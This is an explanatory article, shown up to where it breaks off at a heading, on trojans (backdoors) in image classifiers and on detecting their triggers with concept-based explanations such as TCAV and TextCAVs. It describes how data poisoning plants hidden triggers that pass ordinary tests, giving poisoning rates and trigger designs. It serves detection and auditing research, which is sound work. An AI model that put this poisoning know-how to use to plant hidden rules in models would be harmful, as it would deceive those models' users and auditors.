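# Using concept-based explanations to detect trojans in image classifiers

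## Trojans, triggers and concept-based explanations

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. An image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, has a trojan if a particular feature in a picture makes it output a class that an attacker chose in advance. The feature can be a sticker, a visual style such as wood grain, or an everyday object such as a fork. The classifier behaves much as it should on pictures without the feature, so its users have no obvious reason to suspect a trojan.

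According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the first attack of this kind in *BadNets*. They were worried about the supply chain. Training a large network is expensive, so many organisations pay someone else to do it or download a finished model, without knowing much about what went into it. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a detection programme called TrojAI in 2020, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

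Concept-based explanations are one way to look for trojans. They describe what a classifier responds to in terms of features that a person can name or recognise, in the hope that these will include the trojan's trigger. The main test of this approach is *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), in which Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in one classifier and measured how often people could identify the triggers.

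### From pixels to a class

To a computer a colour picture is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds some offsets, and applies a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations. In symbols, the activations of layer *i* are

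aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where a₀ is the image itself, wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and offsets, and φ is the non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the answer.

Most of the relevant networks are convolutional, so a neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. A person can therefore sometimes describe in words what a late layer's activations represent ("something striped", "something with wheels"), which is harder to do for raw pixels.

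Training runs labelled images through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the network's outputs and the labels. ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs for training image classifiers, and its usual version has 1,000 classes, such as bullfrog and punching bag. ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. Casper and colleagues planted their trojans in one already trained on ImageNet.

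### How relabelled images plant a rule

This procedure does not check *why* a label is right. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means altering some of the training images or their labels so that the model learns a rule the attacker wants.

In the simplest example, Gu and colleagues copied some training images of handwritten digits, brightened a single pixel in the bottom-right corner of each copy, changed the label to a digit of their choice, and trained a standard network on the mixture. That corner is always dark in the ordinary images, so the bright pixel perfectly predicts the false label, and training reduces the error most easily by giving that pixel a great deal of influence. The new rule hardly affects how the network classifies ordinary images, because they lack the bright pixel. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the error on ordinary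 images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the images with the bright pixel did not receive the attacker's label.

They then poisoned a system that locates and classifies traffic signs in photographs. The planted feature was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned system labelled 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a system trained on clean data. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the system classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a late layer of the poisoned sign networks, they also found neurons that activated only when the planted feature was present. This shows that a trojan can leave a distinct trace in the activations, which is encouraging for methods that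 look for trojans inside a network.

Gu and colleagues reported success on digits with poisoned copies making up 10% of the training set, which is a large share. Casper and colleagues needed far less on ImageNet, where they altered 1 image in every 3,000 for a sticker-like patch. Planting all 12 trojans lowered their network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points. A buyer might notice a drop of that size, but only if they knew the original model's accuracy.

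Attackers do not need false labels, either. In what NIST calls a clean-label attack, they change only the images, though this typically takes more poisoned examples.

### Trigger, target, source and success rate

A trojan's trigger is the feature that activates it, and its target class is the class that the model then outputs. In the traffic-sign example, the yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class.

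Some trojans work on any image, while others work only on images of one class, called the source class. Casper and colleagues planted a trojan in which a green star makes the classifier label wallets as orangutans but is supposed to have no effect on other objects. To make the trojan selective, they paired each poisoned wallet image with an image of something else that had the same star but kept its correct label, so that the star alone no longer predicted "orangutan". The TrojAI team used much the same method. A source class makes auditing harder because even the right trigger has no effect on images of other classes.

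Attack success rate measures how reliably a trojan works. It is the share of images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class:

attack success rate = (triggered images assigned to the target class) / (all triggered images).

Papers differ on which images to count in the denominator of the attack success rate. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) counts only images that do not already belong to the target class, whereas *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that only some papers exclude target-class images. The choice matters little with 1,000 classes, but with ten equally common classes, a clean classifier would score about 10% if target-class images were included.

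The trojans in the 2023 test vary widely on this measure. A smiley-face patch produced "bullfrog" in 95.8% of cases, but a fork produced "cicada" in only 30.8%. If an auditor tries one photograph of a fork and gets a sensible answer, that is therefore weak evidence that forks are not a trigger.

### Why an ordinary test set misses it

People usually test a classifier by running it on labelled images held back from training and counting its mistakes. If none of those images contains the trigger, the trojan stays inactive and causes no mistakes. The digit and traffic-sign networks passed this test comfortably. A larger test set of the same kind would not have helped, because ordinary stop signs don't have the attacker's yellow square on them.

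Everyday objects are a slightly different case, because a test set may well contain some. To plant the fork trojan, Casper and colleagues relabelled training images that already contained a fork, roughly 1 in 1,500 of the total. If forks are about as common in the test images, the trojan's 30.8% success rate would cause around 1 test image in 5,000 to be misclassified, lowering the measured accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. That drop is too small to notice in an overall score. To detect the trojan from the test results, someone would have to go through the individual errors and notice that several of the images misclassified as cicadas contain forks.

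### Three tasks that pass under one name

"Detecting a trojan" can mean any of three jobs, and a tool that is good at one may be useless for another.

One task is to decide whether a model as a whole has a trojan. TrojAI's detection rounds mostly focused on this task. Its evaluators generated 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, and teams built programs to identify the trojaned ones. False alarms were a persistent problem. As Reese and colleagues explain, a network that keeps confusing two classes may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. Small changes to an input, known as adversarial examples, can also fool a clean network, and from the outside they look very much like triggers.

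Another task is to find the target class. An ImageNet model has 1,000 candidates. If the trojan also has a source class, there are 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target, which is a serious problem for any method that needs minutes of computation per pair.

The remaining task is to name the trigger, for example as a fork. A positive result from a statistical test on the weights doesn't identify it. Trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a small change that makes the model assign many images to one class, comes closer because it produces a pattern of pixels. But Reese and colleagues report that these patterns are often hard to interpret, as they may lack identifiable features or mix several together beyond recognition. A name is much more useful than such a pattern because an auditor who knows that the trigger is a fork can photograph one, test the model on the photo,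 and search the training data for forks.

Concept-based explanations are mainly for this last job. In the tests by Casper and colleagues, the tools started from the correct target class, and from the source class where there was one. A high score therefore shows that people could recognise a trigger once they were given the right class, but not how well the same tools would pick out a trojaned model from a set of clean ones.

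### What makes an explanation concept-based

In this literature, a concept is a feature that a person can name or recognise, such as "fork", "stripes" or "wood grain". *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys methods that connect such features to a network's neurons or layers. There are three practical ways to look for trojans using concepts.

An auditor can test how a network responds to concepts named in advance. To test "stripes", the auditor runs pictures with and without stripes through the network and records the activations at some layer. A simple classifier fitted to separate the two sets gives a direction in those activations that represents stripes, called a concept activation vector. The auditor then moves the activations of other images slightly in that direction and checks whether the score of a given class rises. If moving towards "fork" raises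 the score for "cicada", a fork may be a trigger and is worth investigating. The results are easy to understand because each concept has a name, but the method will miss a trigger that nobody thought to test.

Feature synthesis needs neither a list nor any images that contain the trigger. A program starts from noise, or from the output of an image generator, and adjusts the picture step by step until the network assigns it to the target class. However, a person must then work out what the picture shows, and Casper and colleagues point out that machine-made features are often difficult to describe.

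Searching real images can avoid that difficulty. SNAFUE, one of Casper and colleagues' methods, first synthesises patches, then searches a collection of natural images for those that produce the most similar activations. It keeps the ones that best fool the classifier when pasted into other images. The auditor gets ordinary photographs, which are easier to describe, but only if the collection contains something close to the trigger.

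Another way to link words to images is CLIP, a model that places both in one shared space, so that a program can measure how well a phrase fits a picture. Lee and colleagues describe a method that uses CLIP to match parts of a network to a list of 20,000 common English words, so nobody has to collect labelled examples of each concept by hand.

A saliency map, by contrast, marks how much each pixel of one image contributed to the output. Grad-CAM, a popular method that Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) used in *SoK* to study poisoned models, highlights the regions that mattered most, based on the gradients of a class score. The map shows where those regions are but not whether their shape, colour or texture was responsible, and it can mark a trigger only if the image already contains one. Even on images that contained the trigger patch, most of the 16 saliency methods that Casper and colleagues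 tested struggled to beat a trivial edge detector at marking it. Saliency maps may still help someone who has already found a suspicious image and wants to examine it more closely.

### What an auditor may have to work with

Which of these tools an auditor can use depends on what they have in hand, and four things make the most difference.

- The model's weights. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) distinguishes defenders with access to a model's internals from those who can only send it queries. Concept vectors require activations, and the usual synthesis methods require gradients, so both assume the weights. Someone limited to queries can still paste candidate objects into pictures and record the answers.
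- Clean images. These are ordinary pictures without the trigger. They serve as backgrounds for a suspected patch and as examples of concepts, and they are usually the easiest item to get.
- The training data. With it an auditor can look for the poisoned images themselves, for instance by clustering their activations. NIST warns that such methods do better when the attacker poisoned a relatively large share of the data. People who download a finished model often have no access to the data, which is why TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training.
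- A clean reference model, meaning a model of the same kind known to have no trojan. Comparison helps to separate a planted rule from the quirks that every such model picks up. Reese and colleagues found that statistical tests on weights did best on smaller models with a set of references available. One detector that NIST describes requires training thousands of comparison models, which is out of the question for most people with a single ImageNet classifier to check.

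## Building a test model whose trojans are known

Even with full access to an ordinary classifier, an auditor may find it hard to tell whether an explanation tool is right. Suppose someone uses a tool to investigate the "cicada" class, and it produces a picture that looks like a fork. The network may respond to forks, or the person may be seeing a fork in what is mostly noise. The correct answer isn't known, so people tend to accept an explanation because it looks convincing.

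Planting trojans avoids this problem. If researchers train a network to label pictures of forks as cicadas, they know that "fork" is a correct answer and can count how often a tool leads people to it. "Spoon" is wrong, even if it looks sensible. Casper and colleagues also favor this kind of test because naming the trigger requires a person to predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar pictures, and because the task resembles the practical one of hunting for unknown bugs. The test also takes fairly little work, since one network can be used to test any number of tools.

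However, the network has also learned features other than the planted rule. A network that recognises real cicadas also responds to wings, so a picture of wings would be an accurate explanation but would still count as a failure here. The test measures whether a tool picks out the planted feature from among the legitimate ones, which is not quite the same as whether its explanations are accurate.

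### Three kinds of trigger

Casper and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet-50 by training it for two more epochs, or full passes, over the ImageNet training set, part of which they had poisoned. They picked each target class, and any source class, at random from the 1,000 available, so the pairings look absurd.

Patch triggers are small pictures pasted onto an image. Each was 64 by 64 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, or about 8% of the area. The researchers varied the colours at random, added noise, chose a random position and blurred the edges. Without the blurring, the network could have learned that sharp edges mean "bullfrog", and the supposedly correct answer, a smiley face, would have been wrong.

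Style triggers change the whole image, so an auditor can't point to one part of it as the trigger. A style-transfer algorithm gives one photograph the colours and textures of another but keeps the original layout. For example, a piggy bank can keep its shape but look like a heap of jellybeans.

Natural-feature triggers require only relabelling images that already contain the trigger object, which the researchers found with a ready-made detector. They chose objects that are not ImageNet classes, although some ImageNet classes are closely related, such as Granny Smith apples and wooden spoons. They consider these trojans perhaps the most realistic of the three types, since the network learns to associate forks with cicadas much as any ImageNet network learns to associate forks with food.

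That realism makes the correct answers less certain. Forks in photographs tend to lie next to plates, and nothing comparable to blurring the edges can stop the network from learning about plates as well. Someone who answered "plate" might therefore be describing the network correctly.

Half of the patch and style trojans are universal, meaning they have no source class. The other half, including the green star, have a source class and are called class-universal. The natural-feature trojans are all universal. The researchers wanted both kinds because some failures of real networks come from a single confusing feature and others from an unusual combination of features.

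### The poisoned images and the finished network

ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images. The researchers used a poisoning rate of 1 in 3,000, or about 430 images, for both patches and styles, and a rate of 1 in 1,500, or about 850 images, for each natural-feature trojan. If the first rate also applies to each trojan separately, the twelve trojans together required around 6,800 poisoned images, just over half a percent of the training set.

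The same network contains four more natural-feature trojans, which the researchers kept secret so that others could try to find them. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) revealed the four triggers after the contest, which was part of a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The table lists all sixteen trojans.

| Trigger | Type | Source class | Target class | Attack success rate |
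|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
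| Fork | Natural feature | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |
| Spoon | Natural feature, secret | Any | Lawn mower | 24.2% |
| Carrot | Natural feature, secret | Any | Drum | 32.2% |
| Chair | Natural feature, secret | Any | Coho salmon | 17.6% |
| Potted plant | Natural feature, secret | Any | Punching bag | 40.0% |

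Each of the four class-universal rates is probably based on only 50 images, since all four are multiples of 2% and ImageNet's validation set (the labelled images held back from training) has 50 images per class. If so, the 82.0% for wood grain has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

The natural-feature trojans stand out because they work only 18 to 43% of the time, even though the researchers poisoned about twice as many images for each as for a patch. One plausible reason is that forks vary in size, angle and lighting, while a patch looks nearly the same every time. The detector probably also missed some forks, and those images kept their correct labels, which would have weakened the link between forks and the target label. An auditor who tried ten photographs of chairs would still have around a one-in-seven chance of never getting "coho salmon".

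The trojans probably don't explain most of the 2.9-point drop in clean accuracy. The earlier estimate for the fork was 0.02 points, and the same estimate for all eight everyday objects together is only about 0.2 points, assuming the secret trojans had the same poisoning rate as the others. The patches and repainted images don't occur in clean data. The rest of the drop may come from the fine-tuning itself, and an auditor could see a similar drop in a network that was fine-tuned without trojans.

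In a preprint of the paper, Casper and colleagues instead report that accuracy fell by less than 2 points and that all but one of the natural-feature trojans worked at least 40% of the time. The table follows the published version and the competition report, which agree.

### Asking people to name the trigger

The researchers tested nine feature-synthesis tools on the twelve disclosed trojans. For each trojan, they used each tool to make 100 pictures and kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. Selecting pictures this way did not require knowing the trigger, so a real auditor could do the same.

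They then wrote ten surveys, one for each of the nine tools and one that combined the pictures from all of them. Each survey went to 100 paid contractors, and nobody could take more than one, because a person who had seen a clear fork in one survey might recognise a vague one in the next. For each trojan, respondents looked at the pictures and chose which of eight options they resembled, so a blind guess was right 12.5% of the time. To check that respondents were paying attention, Casper and colleagues added a question with an obvious answer and discarded the responses of people who got it wrong.

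The wrong options were fairly hard to rule out because the researchers picked things that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. The options were images for the patch and style trojans and words for the natural-feature ones. Comparing scores across trojan types is therefore risky, because matching a picture to another picture is a different task from matching it to a word.

The competition used the same format. Under the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants submitted ten pictures or pieces of text for each of the twelve trojans, and the organisers showed them to 100 contractors. There was no survey for the secret trojans, so entrants had one guess to name each trigger themselves.

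Surveys cost money, so the researchers also tried CLIP as an automatic judge. For each picture, CLIP gives a similarity *s* to each of the eight options, and a standard formula converts these into confidences that add up to one:

confidence in option *k* = exp(*c* · *s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*c* · *s*ⱼ),

where *c* is a constant and the sum runs over all eight options. For most tools the researchers averaged the confidence in the correct option over the ten pictures. Two of the tools made each picture for a different neuron inside the network, so there they used only the picture on which CLIP was most confident. CLIP's scores are therefore average confidences, whereas the human scores are shares of people, and the two are not directly comparable. The researchers found people better and more consistent at the task, and they recommend human trials for now.

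### How large a difference has to be

With 100 respondents, some of the variation between scores is luck. Suppose that each respondent has a probability *p* of choosing the right option, independently of the others. The share of correct answers among *n* respondents then has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals one quarter. With 100 respondents the standard error is thus at most √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, which is the bound that Casper and colleagues give. A score of 50% has a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. (If the attention check left only 90 valid responses, the bound would rise slightly, to 0.053.)

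Comparing two tools on the same trojan involves two such errors. Different people took the two surveys, so the errors are independent, and the standard error of the difference is at most

√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071.

Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for 95% confidence, gives about 0.14. A gap of less than 14 percentage points on a single trojan could easily be due to chance when the scores are near the middle of the range. Smaller gaps can be significant near the ends of the range, such as about 6 points when both tools score around 5%. Nine tools make 36 pairs, and even if the tools were all equally good, one or two pairs might pass the 5% test by chance. The largest gap among those pairs should therefore be around 23 points before it is treated as a real difference.

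These margins only cover chance differences in who took the survey. All 100 respondents for a tool looked at the same pictures, so the margins do not measure how much the score would change if the tool ran again from a different random start.

They also wrongly assume that people who can't recognise anything will guess evenly among the options. TABOR, a trigger-inversion method, produced pictures that Casper and colleagues describe as essentially random noise. Yet 45% of respondents correctly chose jellybeans from TABOR's pictures, almost ten standard errors above chance. The researchers suspect that in such cases the noise happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones. A larger sample would not fix this weakness of multiple choice. An open question ("what do you see here?") probably would have helped, though the answers would have been harder to mark.

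Averages over the twelve trojans need even more caution. The best single tool scored from 1% to 99%, depending on the trojan. If we treat the twelve trojans as a sample of the triggers an attacker might plant, the standard error of that tool's average is about 11 percentage points, so a lead of a few points is little reason to prefer one tool to another.

### Why a real audit is harder

In a real audit, nobody tells the auditor the target class. An auditor of an ImageNet model who wanted ten pictures per class would therefore have to look through 10,000 pictures, most or all of them unrelated to a trojan. The survey had no clean classes and no "none of these" option, so it didn't measure how often people would see a trigger where there isn't one, which is a serious gap for someone who has to decide whether to reject a model.

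Having eight options also makes the task much easier, since a person may pick "fork" from the list without having thought of it unprompted. The four secret trojans are a better test in this respect because entrants had to name the trigger themselves. But they still knew the target class, that a trojan existed, and that its trigger was a natural feature.

The researchers chose triggers that members of the public would easily recognise, but an attacker who expects an audit has good reason to choose ones that are hard to recognise. Planted rules also tend to be unusually strong associations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that finding them may therefore be much easier than finding flaws that a network picks up by accident.

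In one way the survey was harder than an audit. The respondents were not specialists and had only the set of pictures. An auditor can also test a suspicion on the model, so even a vague hint might be useful.

The researchers acknowledge that three types of trojan do not cover every feature that can make a network fail, and that the results may depend on details of the design because it uses only twelve trojans and multiple-choice questions. They conclude that it is unclear how much a failure on this benchmark should count against a tool. That seems a little generous to tools that people want to use for finding trojans, since most of the simplifications make the task easier. A tool that can't reveal a visible object when the user already knows the target class is unlikely to do better when the user doesn't know it. Success is harder to interpret, especially as all the survey scores come from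 one trained ResNet-50. Casper and colleagues' description of trojan tests as a "basic sanity check" in their competition report is about right.

### Later tests with a known answer

There seems to be no ImageNet-scale successor from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether people can name a planted trigger, although a less visible one may exist. The closest later work tests explanations against other kinds of planted behaviour.

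In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 image-recognition models with known quirks, such as a bird detector that favours birds on beaches. This set is much larger and more varied than twelve trojans in one network. They added each quirk without training, by pairing an existing object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute and lowering the object's score if the attribute is missing. These models work well for testing tools that only need a model's outputs, but they are less suitable for tools that look for a learned rule in the activations, because no network has learned the rule.

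The scoring is also different. Li and colleagues tested an AI agent that writes a description of the quirk. In one of their two measures, a language model chose whether this description or one from a rival method was closer to the truth. It chose the agent's about 60% of the time for models with strong quirks. This score is relative, so both descriptions could be wrong. They also reported outright success for ten extra models with two quirks each. The agent found both in 80% of the models where the two attributes had to occur together, but in only 20% of those where either one was enough.

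*Hide and Seek* (2026) gave each class a block of its own colour, added the block to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of ten percentage points, and trained a separate classifier at each rate. It then tested whether the importance that explanation methods assigned to concepts changed with the classifier's reliance on the blocks. Casper and colleagues' benchmark has no such range of rates, and adding one would help show how weak a trojan can be before a tool misses it. But the *Hide and Seek* experiment measures a correlation across the eleven classifiers, and it didn't test whether anyone could identify the coloured block from an explanation.

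## Testing the classifier for concepts named in advance

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can paste it into pictures and see how the classifier responds. This gets slow with thousands of candidate triggers and 1,000 possible target classes. Concept activation vectors give a quicker test. The original method, TCAV, needs example pictures of every concept, but the later TextCAVs needs only a word or short phrase, so an auditor can try a whole dictionary.

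### From example pictures to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test for forks, the auditor records one layer's activations for pictures of forks and for random pictures, so that each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. In one of the original experiments, 30 pictures per concept were enough.

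Next, the auditor fits a linear classifier, which places a flat boundary between the fork points and the random points. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the forks. The auditor should check the boundary on pictures that weren't used in the fitting. If it doesn't separate forks from random pictures much better than chance, the vector doesn't represent forks and the test should stop there.

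Now write *a* for the activations of a picture *x* at that layer, and *z*ₖ(*a*) for the score that the rest of the network gives to class *k*, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Concept sensitivity is the rate at which this score changes as the activations move along *v*:

S(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*z*ₖ(*a* + ε*v*) − *z*ₖ(*a*)] / ε = ∇*z*ₖ(*a*) · *v*.

The gradient ∇*z*ₖ(*a*) lists how strongly the score depends on each activation. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of *v* and adds up the results. If S(*x*) is positive for "cicada", making the picture's activations in this layer slightly more fork-like raises the cicada score.

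To get a result for the whole class, Kim and colleagues count how often the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV score = (images of class *k* with S(*x*) > 0) / (all images of class *k*).

This measure uses only the sign of each sensitivity. A concept that slightly raises the class score on every picture gets a 1, and so does a concept that greatly raises it on every picture. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead, and size matters for finding trojans.

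The formula uses images of the class itself, here cicadas, but a trojan acts on pictures of other things. At most layers the gradient differs from picture to picture, so an auditor looking for a trojan would probably do better to measure sensitivity on ordinary pictures from many classes, or on pictures of the suspected source class.

### Ruling out meaningless vectors

Any two sets of pictures will produce some boundary and therefore some vector, even if the "concept" pictures are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh set of random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect if the concept had no consistent effect. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that compares the concept's scores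 with those of vectors fitted to random pictures alone, which avoids assuming that such vectors average exactly 0.5.

The test works well for a handful of concepts but is much less useful for a long list. If an auditor tests 5,000 irrelevant concepts against one class at the usual 5% threshold, about 250 will pass by chance. People who search for trojans therefore rank the concepts and look at those at the top.

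Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a word printed at the bottom, and varied how often the word matched the picture. A network could learn to use the object, the word, or both. The researchers measured how much each network relied on the words by removing them and seeing how far accuracy fell. All four networks relied more on the object than on the word for cabs, but the balance varied for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people judged the same thing from saliency maps, they picked the more important feature 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

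A printed word is a lot like a patch trigger, so this result is encouraging. But the researchers knew there were two candidates and had example pictures of both. Someone auditing a downloaded model won't have that knowledge or those pictures.

### Getting a vector from a phrase

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, removed the need for example pictures by using CLIP, which can turn a phrase such as "fork" into a vector. That vector can't be used directly in the classifier, because the classifier's activations form a different space with a different number of dimensions. So they trained a linear map, *h*, from CLIP's space to the classifier's, and a second, *g*, in the opposite direction.

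Training uses ordinary pictures without concept labels. Let *c* be CLIP's vector for a picture and *a* the classifier's activations for the same picture. The reconstruction loss penalises the maps for failing to turn one into the other:

‖*h*(*c*) − *a*‖² + ‖*g*(*a*) − *c*‖².

Text can't take part in this, since an image classifier has no activations for a sentence. Nicolson and colleagues bring it in through a cycle loss, which penalises any change when a vector goes to the other space and back. With *t* for CLIP's vector for a piece of text, the cycle loss is

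‖*h*(*g*(*a*)) − *a*‖ + ‖*g*(*h*(*c*)) − *c*‖ + ‖*g*(*h*(*t*)) − *t*‖.

After training, the concept vector for a phrase is *v* = *h*(*t*). For ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues trained the maps for 20 epochs on a fifth of the training images. They do this once per classifier, and each new concept then requires one pass of a phrase through CLIP and one multiplication.

The last term of the cycle loss only requires that a text vector stay nearly the same after being mapped to the classifier's activation space and back. Training does not directly require *h*("fork") to lie close to the activations that forks produce. Before relying on a particular phrase, an auditor can check this by computing a vector from a few photographs of the concept, as in TCAV, and measuring the angle between that vector and the mapped text vector.

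### Why the penultimate layer is a special case

Nicolson and colleagues take all their activations from the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. From there, each score is a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset:

*z*ₖ(*a*) = *w*ₖ · *a* + *b*ₖ.

The gradient of this expression is *w*ₖ, whatever the value of *a*, so the sensitivity is

S = *w*ₖ · *v*.

The picture *x* has dropped out. The auditor can read *w*ₖ straight from the model's weights, so once *h* exists the test needs no images at all. (This holds for the raw class scores. The gradient of a class probability would still depend on the picture, because the final step compares all the scores with each other.)

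It also makes the TCAV score useless at this layer. Every image of the class has the same sensitivity, so either all of them count as positive or none do, and the score is 1 or 0. A vector in a random direction would score 1 about half the time. Nicolson and colleagues instead rank concepts by S itself. This ranking depends on the length of *v* as well as its direction, so it makes sense to scale all the vectors to length one first, as Kim and colleagues do.

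Testing at the penultimate layer has a drawback for trojans with a source class, such as the green star on wallets. If the earlier layers combine the star and the wallet into a single feature, the vectors for "green star" and "wallet" may each match it poorly. Measuring sensitivity on pictures of wallets doesn't solve this, because sensitivity at this layer is the same for every picture.

### Looking for a trojan with a list of words

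A search with TextCAVs goes roughly as follows.

1. Build a vocabulary. For ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues asked a language model for things commonly seen around each class, its visual parts, and the broader categories it belongs to. They dropped plurals, articles and phrases of more than two words. Where CLIP's vectors for several phrases had a cosine similarity above 0.9, meaning that they pointed in almost the same direction, they kept only the shortest phrase.
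2. Train the maps for the suspect model, and train another pair for a clean reference model, since the two models have different activations.
3. Compute S for every phrase and every class in both models.
4. Subtract the reference model's sensitivity from the suspect model's, and sort the phrases for each class by the difference.
5. Look at the top few phrases and test any odd ones on the suspect model with real pictures.

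The auditor has to test every phrase in the vocabulary on every class, because a language model asked about cicadas is unlikely to suggest forks but may well suggest them when asked about plates. With 5,000 phrases and 1,000 classes, this means computing five million sensitivities, which takes a laptop seconds.

Subtraction matters because a class has many legitimate concepts. For a standard ResNet-50, the phrases with the highest sensitivity for "bullfrog" included "green frog", "boreal toad" and "snapping turtle", and those for "bucket" included "diaper pail" and "watering can". In the trojaned network, an apple also triggers "bucket", but "apple" would have to outrank all the phrases for pails and flower pots to reach the top of the raw list.

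The following numbers are invented to show how this works. They are sensitivities for the class "cicada".

| Phrase | Suspect model | Clean reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| insect | 9.1 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| wings | 7.8 | 7.9 | −0.1 |
| tree bark | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| leaf | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| fork | 3.1 | −0.6 | 3.7 |
| plate | 1.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| bicycle | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

In the suspect model, "fork" ranks fifth out of seven phrases, and it could easily rank fiftieth among thousands. After subtraction, it ranks first by a wide margin. "Plate" also rises, either because the network learned something about plates from the poisoned photographs or because the vectors for "fork" and "plate" overlap. The auditor can find out which by testing the model on images of forks without plates and plates without forks.

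Two models may have sensitivities on different scales. If every number in the suspect model were twice as large, "insect" would have the biggest difference. A simple fix is to first standardise each model's sensitivities for a class by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

Nicolson used this kind of subtraction in the 2024 competition and named all four secret triggers, as Casper and colleagues report. The clean model was a pretrained ImageNet network. The trojaned network had also started out as one, so the two were probably more similar than any pair of models most auditors could get.

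### A chest X-ray model with a planted bias

Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on a medical classifier that they had deliberately biased. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to label chest X-rays with four conditions or "no finding". One condition was atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung. For a second model, they removed from the training data every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. In the remaining data, every patient with atelectasis also had a device, so the model could learn to look for the device.

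This was hard to detect from the usual accuracy figures. The researchers used the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. For atelectasis, it fell from 0.73 to 0.68 on the ordinary test set. On a test set with the same bias as the training data, it rose to 0.81, so a hospital that tested the model on data collected in the same way would have thought it performed well.

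The researchers' vocabulary was 5,000 random sentences from the radiologists' reports that came with the images, and they replaced the general CLIP with a version for biomedical images. They ranked the sentences by sensitivity and read the top 50 for each class. For atelectasis, 44 of the biased model's top 50 sentences mentioned support devices, compared with 13 of the standard model's. One of the biased model's top sentences was "ET and NG tubes positioned appropriately", which refers to breathing and feeding tubes. The concept relevance score, the share of the top 50 that relate to the condition itself, fell from 0.56 (28 sentences) in the standard model to 0.04 (two sentences) in the biased one. For the other four labels, the score changed by at most 0.10.

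The effect is too large to attribute easily to chance, even though the researchers compared only one model of each kind and judged the sentences themselves. The comparison also shows why a reference is useful. The standard model had 13 device sentences in its top 50, and an auditor who saw only that list might well have suspected a problem.

However, the bias differs from a trojan in some ways. The researchers changed no labels, and the misleading feature appeared in all the atelectasis images. A poisoned feature may appear in only a small share of the target class's training images, so a trojan could leave a much weaker trace. The vocabulary was also almost ideal, because radiologists routinely write about tubes and pacemakers.

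Even the standard model's lists contained irrelevant sentences. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the classifier may really use unexpected features, the map *h* may be inaccurate, or the gradients may be noisy. At the penultimate layer, the gradient is a fixed row of weights that doesn't vary between pictures, so the first two explanations look more likely.

### Results that depend on the layer and the pictures

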